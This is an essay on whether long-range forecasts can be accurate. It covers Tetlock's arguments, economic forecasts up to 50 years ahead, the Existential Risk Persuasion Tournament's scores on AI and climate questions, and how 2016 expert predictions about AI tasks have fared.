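Writing out the steps can even improve a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each was right about one step and wrong about the other. If they had compared their reasoning and each had persuaded the other on the step they understood better, both would have put each step at 90% and arrived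 at 81%.

Skeptics also point to structural breaks, which are sudden changes, such as a war or an invention, that might make everything forecasters learned before them useless. Tetlock and colleagues reply, on behalf of the optimists, that giving a good track record no weight requires certainty that such a break has left no past lesson that still applies.

Anyone who makes a long-range forecast therefore has to forecast breaks too. Suppose a forecaster's skill lasts until a break destroys all of it, and the chance of such a break is 2% each year. The chance of avoiding a break is then 60% over 25 years, 36% over 50 and 13% over 100, and expected skill shrinks in the same proportion. Neither simply extending a trend, which assumes breaks never happen, nor dismissing every 25-year forecast, which assumes they are very likely each year, is a safe default.

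Real breaks also tend to leave some knowledge intact. The collapse of the Soviet Union overturned much of what experts on Eastern Europe believed in 1988, but it didn't change how hard it is to enrich uranium.

Breaks might still reduce accuracy most among the forecasters with the best records. Tetlock and colleagues found that their most accurate forecasters came closest to treating risks as constant over time. This works well while events keep happening at a steady rate, but it would lead to poor forecasts if, say, border changes suddenly became several times more common.

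Finally, long-range forecasters get almost no feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who makes a first 25-year forecast at age 30 won't learn the result until 55. Tetlock and colleagues consider feedback critical for turning professional knowledge into accurate judgments.

Forecasters can practise on shorter questions instead. Tetlock and colleagues cite research on short-range questions in which training improved accuracy by 8% to 12% and picking out superforecasters improved it by 25% to 40%. Learning to notice one's own overconfidence may also help with long-range questions, but getting faster at reacting to news may not.

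Nobody in the 1988 and 1997 surveys could have learned from earlier 25-year results, yet both groups beat the base-rate rule on proliferation and borders. So forecasters can do better than the base rate without feedback at the same horizon, at least on some subjects. They can draw on other knowledge, such as engineering or history. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest training people on computer simulations of battlefields or financial markets, where forecasters could quickly learn whether they can tell self-correcting systems from ones that run out of control.

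### Why some things stay predictable

Taken literally, the claim that all forecasts decline to chance is false. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where we can be fairly confident it will still be in a million years. But Tarsney notes that burying the object wouldn't improve the far future, because the difference it makes is unimportant. The disagreement is about whether anything that matters is similarly durable.

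Some important things change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues suggest national borders and countries' rankings by income, life expectancy or corruption as examples. A forecaster who knows the current ranking knows a lot about the ranking in ten years.

When a trend is steady, a forecast can become more likely to be right as its horizon lengthens. Suppose a country's income per person grows by 2% in an average year, but growth varies randomly with an annual standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The chance that income will be higher next year than today is about 69%. Over 25 years, the expected growth adds up to 50 points, but the standard deviation rises only to 20 points because good and bad years partly cancel. The chance that income will be higher after 25 years than today is therefore over 99%. The forecast of the exact level becomes less precise over the same period, so whether the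 long run is harder to predict depends on the question. The calculation assumes that the average growth rate stays the same.

Forecasters can also predict that something will happen without knowing when. Tetlock and colleagues compare this to assessing houses on unstable hillsides. A structural engineer can't say in which year a house will slide, but can estimate the risk from the slope, the soil, the foundations and the storms. Suppose one house has a 3% chance of sliding each year and another has a 0.1% chance. After one year, both are probably still standing. After 50 years, there is a 78% chance that the first will have slid, compared with 5% for the second. If exactly one of them slides within 50 years, there is about a 99% chance that it will be the first, compared with 97% for a single year, so the engineer's ranking of the houses is no less reliable over the longer period.

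Skeptics could call many of these forecasts obvious, which is fair when anyone could have made them, as with the forecast that there will be conflicts. But few people can tell which house is on unstable soil. A forecast about that house may be enough for someone deciding whether to buy it, while someone deciding when to move out needs the date.

### Economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead

Economists can test some of these ideas on long statistical records. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses 136 series of yearly data, most running from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. The forecasts came from statistical models, so their accuracy shows whether the past contains usable information about the next few decades, but it isn't evidence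 about human judgment.

Lunsford and West gave each model 48 years of data and had it forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that would contain the true average 68% of the time if the model were well calibrated.

For variables that tend to return to an average, such as economic growth, one of the best models was an AR(1), which predicts that part of any gap from the average will close each year. For variables that drift, such as interest rates, the best was a random walk, which predicts no change, with a range that widens as the horizon grows. The table shows how often the true average fell within the predicted range.

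| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variables that return to an average (AR(1))** | | | |
| Median result | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Middle half of results | 61–80% | 53–78% | 28–80% |
| **Variables that drift (random walk)** | | | |
| Median result | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Middle half of results | 58–77% | 39–84% | 44–89% |

Lunsford and West concluded that these models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but no model was at 50 years. Their case for the random walk at 25 years relies partly on another test, which checks whether outcomes are spread evenly across the whole forecast distribution. They reached the same conclusions about 10 and 25 years in a 2026 version of the study, which also appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

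These results are some evidence against the argument from structural breaks. The first forecasts covered the years after 1918, so the test period includes the Great Depression, the Second World War and the high inflation of the 1970s. Simple models that assumed no breaks still gave tolerable ranges for periods of up to 25 years.

The forecasts were easier than their horizons suggest, though, because they were for averages over the whole period rather than for the final year alone. A 25-year average of economic growth includes next year's growth, and booms and slumps partly cancel out. Choosing the right model also takes knowledge that a forecaster in 1918 might not have had. For the drifting variables, a model that always predicted a return to the past average gave ranges that contained the outcome only 13% of the time at 10 years and 4% at 50.

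The failure at 50 years is hard to interpret because there was so little history to test. A typical series had room for only two 50-year periods that didn't overlap. With two independent tests, a perfectly calibrated model would be right both times in 46% of series, once in 44%, and not at all in 10%. So we would expect widely scattered results even if the model had no faults. Testing many countries helps less than it seems to, because they went through the same wars and slumps. The study doesn't show that economies become unpredictable somewhere between 25 and 50 years.

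Good calibration at 25 years also doesn't show that the models had much predictive skill. Anyone can make 68% of their ranges contain the true value by giving extremely wide ranges for 68% of questions and extremely narrow ones for the rest. The random walk stayed calibrated by giving wider ranges. For drifting variables, its typical range was about 3 times as wide as the past-average model's at 10 years, 6 times at 25 and 12 times at 50. It also always predicted no change, so it gave equal chances to a rise and a fall in interest rates. Such forecasts can be well calibrated without indicating whether rates will rise or fall in a given period.

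A forecast with a narrower range rules out more. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, gives two examples. The models forecast labour productivity growth of 1.5% a year, with a range of 1% to 2%. Over 25 years, growth at those limits would raise output per hour by 28% or 64%, which a planner could use. The forecast for long-term interest rates was 1%, with a range of −1.7% to 3.7%, which is much less useful for deciding how much a government can afford to borrow.

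Lunsford and West also scored the ranges with a measure that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For drifting variables, the random walk's typical score was 48% better than the past-average model's at 10 years, 17% better at 25 and 9% better at 50. Skill relative to the past-average model therefore fell quickly but was still above zero at 50 years, although results varied so much that the random walk did worse than that model for many series.

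For variables that return to an average, the AR(1) scored about the same as the past-average model at every horizon, including ten years. By this measure, it had no skill over the baseline, although its ranges were better calibrated. A calibrated range for economic growth is valuable to someone planning a pension system, even if it comes from little more than the historical average.

### Radical skeptics and moderate meliorists

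Tetlock and colleagues divide opinion about long-range forecasting into two camps, which Tetlock first described in 2005. Radical skeptics think long-range forecasting soon becomes hopeless. They believe small accidents change the course of history, and nobody can detect these accidents in time or tell whether their effects will fade or grow, so apparent long-range skill is luck. Moderate meliorists think long-range forecasting often fails but doesn't have to. They expect pockets of predictability that last until an outside shock ends them, and they think such shocks are often somewhat predictable too.

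Skeptics and meliorists can both explain away almost any result. Skeptics can say that experts did well because the questions were easy or the period was unusual, and meliorists can blame poor results on the choice of subject, a small sample or poorly motivated forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues think neither position is falsifiable until its supporters say in advance what results they expect.

They therefore propose that the camps bet their reputations on the outcome of jointly designed studies. Each camp would nominate hard but fair questions for the other, so that neither could choose convenient ones. The camps would bet on an effect size, meaning the average gap between specialists' and generalists' scores divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. Skeptics might predict an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while meliorists might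 predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The 2023 study had already found that specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, with an effect of 0.4. Taken at face value, that result is about 800 times more likely under the meliorists' bet than under the skeptics'. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse, with an effect of about −0.08, which is about six times more likely under the skeptics' bet.

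But these ratios don't allow for chance error in the measured effects. If a study has only 25 independent questions, the chance error in an effect size is about 0.2. Allowing for that reduces the ratios to about three to one for the meliorists on proliferation and two to one for the skeptics on borders, so the two nearly cancel. The study had more than 100 items on each subject, but they were far from independent, so the smaller ratios may be more realistic. The results also include five-year forecasts, which the skeptics' bet doesn't cover.

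The proposed bet also tests whether specialists beat generalists, which is a narrower question than whether accuracy falls to chance. Specialists did not beat generalists in forecasts about borders, yet both groups beat the base-rate rule at 25 years. A skeptic could therefore win the bet even though everyone's forecasts were better than chance. To test the broader claim, the camps would also have to agree on a baseline in advance and bet on how far forecasters will beat it.

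### Is the limit in the world or in the forecaster?

Forecasts may be poor because nothing a forecaster could know settles the outcome yet, or because people fail to use what they could know. Better forecasters would help only in the second case. Which explanation is right has become a practical question because the best AI systems are now close to the best humans on short-range questions.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out the disagreement. Daniel Reeves, a researcher who has studied prediction markets, thinks people may already be near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that betting markets on sports and film revenues had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Thousands of motivated bettors improved so little on the models that perhaps there was little more to know.

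The post's author replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning teams and losing teams. The markets still had only a small advantage over a model based on each team's record.

Forecasters seem able to show more skill on world events than on sports. The best sports forecasts beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 in Brier score. Professional forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus beat it by about 0.13, on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. Part of that gap may come from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

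The author is about 70% confident that AI will eventually forecast far better than the best humans, but expects its accuracy to remain limited. The post estimates that limit by comparison with past improvements, including the lead chess programs have built over human champions since 1997. By these rough estimates, if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average.

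If AI systems become much more accurate than the best humans, that would show that events are more predictable than human accuracy suggested. If they level off just above human accuracy, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be either the unpredictability of events or limits in the systems' training.

Even a clear result on short-range questions would be weak evidence about questions that take decades to resolve. In a chaotic system where errors double every year, a forecaster who starts with half the error gains only one more year of useful foresight, but in a system that changes slowly, the same improvement might last for decades.

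The post suggests that greater forecasting skill could greatly improve predictions of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A forecaster who understood AI and economics well enough would know whether current methods can produce AI able to do those jobs, and whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more productive. The author thinks such a forecaster could know almost everything relevant to the answer, apart from accidents such as an asteroid strike. But the answer also depends on future political decisions, such as whether governments will restrict the use of AI at work, and knowing more about AI and economics may not help much in predicting those.

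## Are good short-range forecasters also right about the long run?

Even if some events are predictable decades ahead, the people with the best short-range records may not be the best at predicting them. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about near and distant dates, then wait to see who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute began such a test in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

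### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of superforecasters or groups of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise their own forecasts once more.

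Participants debated 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates, which is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives a total of 172. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the range of dates should eventually let the researchers compare people's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050.

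The organisers could reward accuracy on the near questions within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere points out a similar problem. If AI makes everyone unimaginably rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth very little, so forecasters have a reason to bet against it.

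For long-range questions, the tournament therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. If the others' median forecast for some event by 2100 is 4%, someone who predicted they would say 5% earns more than someone who predicted 20%, and the organisers can pay both without waiting until 2100. The hope is that if everyone is looking for the truth and expects the others to find it, the best guess about the others' answer is also the best guess about the event. Participants could also win bonuses for written arguments that others found persuasive.

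However, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting shared mistakes. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to say 4% does best by predicting 4%. The forecasting newsletter Predictions doubted that reciprocal scoring was a good substitute for accuracy, and considered the long-range answers more like an opinion poll than a set of forecasts.

The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, but this is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, those with typical views will predict the group well whether or not the group is right.

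### A disagreement that discussion didn't settle

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of discussion changed few minds.

Karger and colleagues think this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, rather than weighing evidence impartially, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

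Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, when the details were hard to remember. Another doubted that written comment threads could resolve such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months debating existential risk.

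### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

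Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on these. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to about the 84th percentile. The evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

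Over these three years, combining many people's forecasts therefore helped more than five times as much as choosing the best group rather than the worst. Averaging also improved accuracy in the 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997, although the specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear proliferation.

Both groups forecast AI progress badly. The table shows the average probability they gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

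| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended heavily on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they are counted as one result, the ratio is closer to three to one, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

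The climate results suggest another explanation, which is that people who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

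The superforecasters may also have made some of their errors because they didn't know the state of AI at the time. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2024 was $35 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI by this much. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

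### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The researchers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future deserve more trust. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

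Superforecasters did not have a better record than experts on these questions, and more accurate participants did not give lower estimates of AI risk than less accurate ones. This undermines the argument that because superforecasters have better records than experts, their low estimates are more likely to be right.

But it doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-range questions. None of the questions about 2050 or 2100 has resolved, so the researchers compared people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, not with their long-range accuracy. Skilled forecasters could be much better at long range even if skill and belief are uncorrelated. Suppose the best estimate of some risk, given everything people could know today, is 5%. Four skilled forecasters say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four unskilled ones say 1%, 1%, 9% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so skill and belief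 are uncorrelated, but the skilled forecasters are far closer to the best estimate.

A correlation could also exist and be too small to detect. Someone's score on 38 questions, some of them closely related, reflects luck as well as skill. Luck shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of scores} \times \text{reliability of beliefs}}.$$

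The reliability of the scores is the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences in skill. Suppose reliability is 20%, the researchers measured beliefs perfectly, and the true correlation between skill and belief is 0.3. The observed correlation would then average only about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would probably have missed a real, moderate relationship.

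Participants in the tournament may also have been too similar in skill for the comparison to work well. Height matters in basketball, but it is less useful for predicting who will score most within a professional team, because nearly all the players are tall. The questions clearly distinguished participants from the public but may have been poor at distinguishing between capable forecasters.

The estimates of long-range risk may be unreliable too. Members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when researchers asked for the chance of human extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage. An answer that changes substantially with the wording of the question can't correlate strongly with anything. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less,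 but nobody had tested this on them.

The most important limitation may be that the two sides in the AI debate made similar short-range forecasts. Another commenter quotes the tournament's 2023 report as saying that the participants most and least concerned about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-range indicators. People who make the same forecasts get the same scores, however much they disagree about 2100, so more questions of the same kind would make the scores more precise but still not show which side was right.

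### Do short-range habits help or hurt?

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives several reasons why excellent short-range forecasters might be poorly suited to long-range questions. Long-range questions lack quick feedback, and practice on short ones may teach habits that work badly over decades. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for predicting the next six months, but it could be a serious mistake over thirty years. Forecasters may not notice the problem, because they often can't say where their intuitions came from.

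The habit of predicting no change is especially hard to correct. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a global pandemic each year, so that one takes 50 years to occur on average. Sempere says that by then, a forecaster who says 2% every year will have a worse record than one who says almost zero. This is true only until the pandemic starts. After 49 quiet years, the 2% forecaster has a total Brier penalty of about 0.02, and someone who always says zero has none. If a pandemic occurs in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1, and the 2% forecaster has the slightly better record.

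But there is an even chance that no pandemic will occur in the first 34 years, so anyone who picks forecasters by their records over a few years will usually favour the one who ignores the risk. In the XPT, for example, the no-change rule did at least as well as the typical participant on questions that included many rare events.

Sempere also thinks forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. The XPT's AI results fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. From 2024 to 2030, spending would nearly double at 11% a year but grow almost sixfold at 34%. Expecting slow change isn't always a mistake, though. It helped superforecasters on climate technology, where even their forecasts turned out too optimistic.

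Good short-range forecasters also disagree with each other about the long run. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the tournament's superforecasters with the forecasting group Samotsvety. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' closest equivalents were 1% and 20.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because Samotsvety was forecasting an AI that could pass a demanding conversation test, while the superforecasters were forecasting whether a philosopher would say that AGI existed. The superforecasters also made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Still, if forecasters with good records differ this much, a good record is not much help in deciding which long-range forecast to trust.

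There is also some reason to expect skill to transfer to longer horizons. Many of the habits that distinguish superforecasters, such as starting from base rates, don't depend on the horizon. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) summarises Tetlock's description of them as people who treat beliefs as hypotheses, think in numbers and change their minds when the facts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that their advantage also lasted from one year's tournament to the next, though each year's questions were short-range.

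These habits could matter more when feedback is slow. If Karger and colleagues are right that people reason more carelessly when nobody will check their answers soon, forecasters who have learned to look for contrary evidence should have an advantage. But the XPT superforecasters were no easier to persuade than the experts, and outsiders can't tell whether they resisted weak arguments or ignored strong ones.

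Some superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate was a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the second number can't be lower. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey didn't reward accuracy or include discussion, so people may have answered quickly. Even so, the results suggest that superforecasters don't automatically apply their usual care to long-range questions.

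Observers largely failed to foresee the rise of language models, and Sempere suspects that forecasters may not be considering the correct account of AI's future. Even so, Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI. Other methods have the same problem. People who write scenarios, for example, may assume even more firmly that they know what kinds of events are coming, and may have no way to discover that all their scenarios are wrong.

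### What the 2030 questions can test

The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. That is still not a long-range horizon, but the researchers will be able to check whether the people who did best by 2025 also do best over a longer period. The questions cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, US spending on computer research, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

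In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for questions that would divide the two sides of the AI debate more sharply. Those concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the long-range risk. Such questions could provide evidence about that risk that the first 38 could not.

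The tournament also asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the median AI expert said 2046 (2029 to 2100). If such a system appears by 2030, it will fall well outside the superforecasters' range and barely inside the experts'.

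One of the most striking disagreements is over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A "yes" is nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a "no" is only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', so a "no" would be almost no evidence about who forecast better. Even a "yes" would be weak evidence about experts in general, because the 9% is the median of only five people, as Hadshar's figures show. The median across experts in all fields was 3%.

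Bostrom does not appear to have affirmed by early December 2026 that AGI exists. In September 2025 he said that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI, as Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. A year later, he said that AI agents had human-like consciousness for all practical purposes, according to NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026), but that claim is about consciousness, not general intelligence. In late November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported his views on what advanced AI could eventually do for life expectancy, but no statement that AGI exists.

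Others went further in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The answer to the tournament's question depends only on what Bostrom says, so a "no" in 2030 could reflect his standards as much as the state of AI.

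## How have long-range forecasts about AI turned out so far?

The persuasion tournament's questions about 2050 and 2100 won't resolve for decades, but some earlier AI forecasts are now more than ten years old. Most are a poor test of forecasting skill because they lack probabilities or concern only one event, human-level AI. The best test is a 2016 survey that asked researchers how likely AI was to master each of 32 tasks within ten years.

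### Predictions made before 2016

In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were roughly divided between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Human-level AI had not arrived by 1992 or by 2022, so the 20-year and 50-year forecasts were wrong.

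This group was not as absurdly optimistic as early AI researchers are reputed to have been. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had still not been shown wrong by 2015. The poll can't tell us much more than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that it seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to pick an answer that didn't match their forecast. Those who chose "more than 50" have been right so far, but that answer has no upper limit, so it would be right even if human-level AI arrived in 2400.

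AI forecasters' reputation for optimism may come from public statements. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers a collection of predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. The six predictions made before 1980 probably had AI arriving sooner than those made afterward. People who made public statements also predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it.

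Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an earlier version of this collection in 2012. In *How we're predicting AI* (2015), they report that the 95 predictions contradicted each other considerably, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. For years people cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

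The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

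Armstrong then compared the groups properly and found that 54% of researchers working specifically on human-level AI predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. These differences don't show which group is most accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

A few people gave probabilities for specific dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. The overall medians were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040 of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. No such machine existed in 2022, which was the more likely outcome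 given a 10% forecast.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. They asked about human-level AI and about when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. At least 24 respondents considered each task.

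Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

The two formats gave different results, although they should have given the same ones. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years under the first format and only 16 under the second.

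The ten years ended in mid-2026. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%, then the median ten-year probability from people who answered in the second format, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The 2023 verdicts come from Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). No later scoring of all 32 tasks seems to have been published, so the verdicts for December 2026 are provisional. "Unclear" means the task as worded has no clear public test.

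| Task | 50% date | Chance within 10 years | Done by February 2023? | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2019 | 90% | No | Unclear |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Sort images into classes it has never seen | 2021 or 2026, by format | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 55% | No | Unclear |
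| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players from screen video | 2022 | 70% | No | Unclear |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 40% | No | Unclear |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 2024 | 65% | Yes | Yes |
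| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Do telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | 40% | No | Probably |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 58% | No | Probably not |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | 50% | No | Probably |
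| Recognise a new object from one picture | 2025 | 25% | No | Probably |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films alone | 2026 | 30% | No | Unclear |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Explain its own moves in games | 2026 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
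| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 2027 | 60% | No | Probably |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | 28% | No | Unclear |
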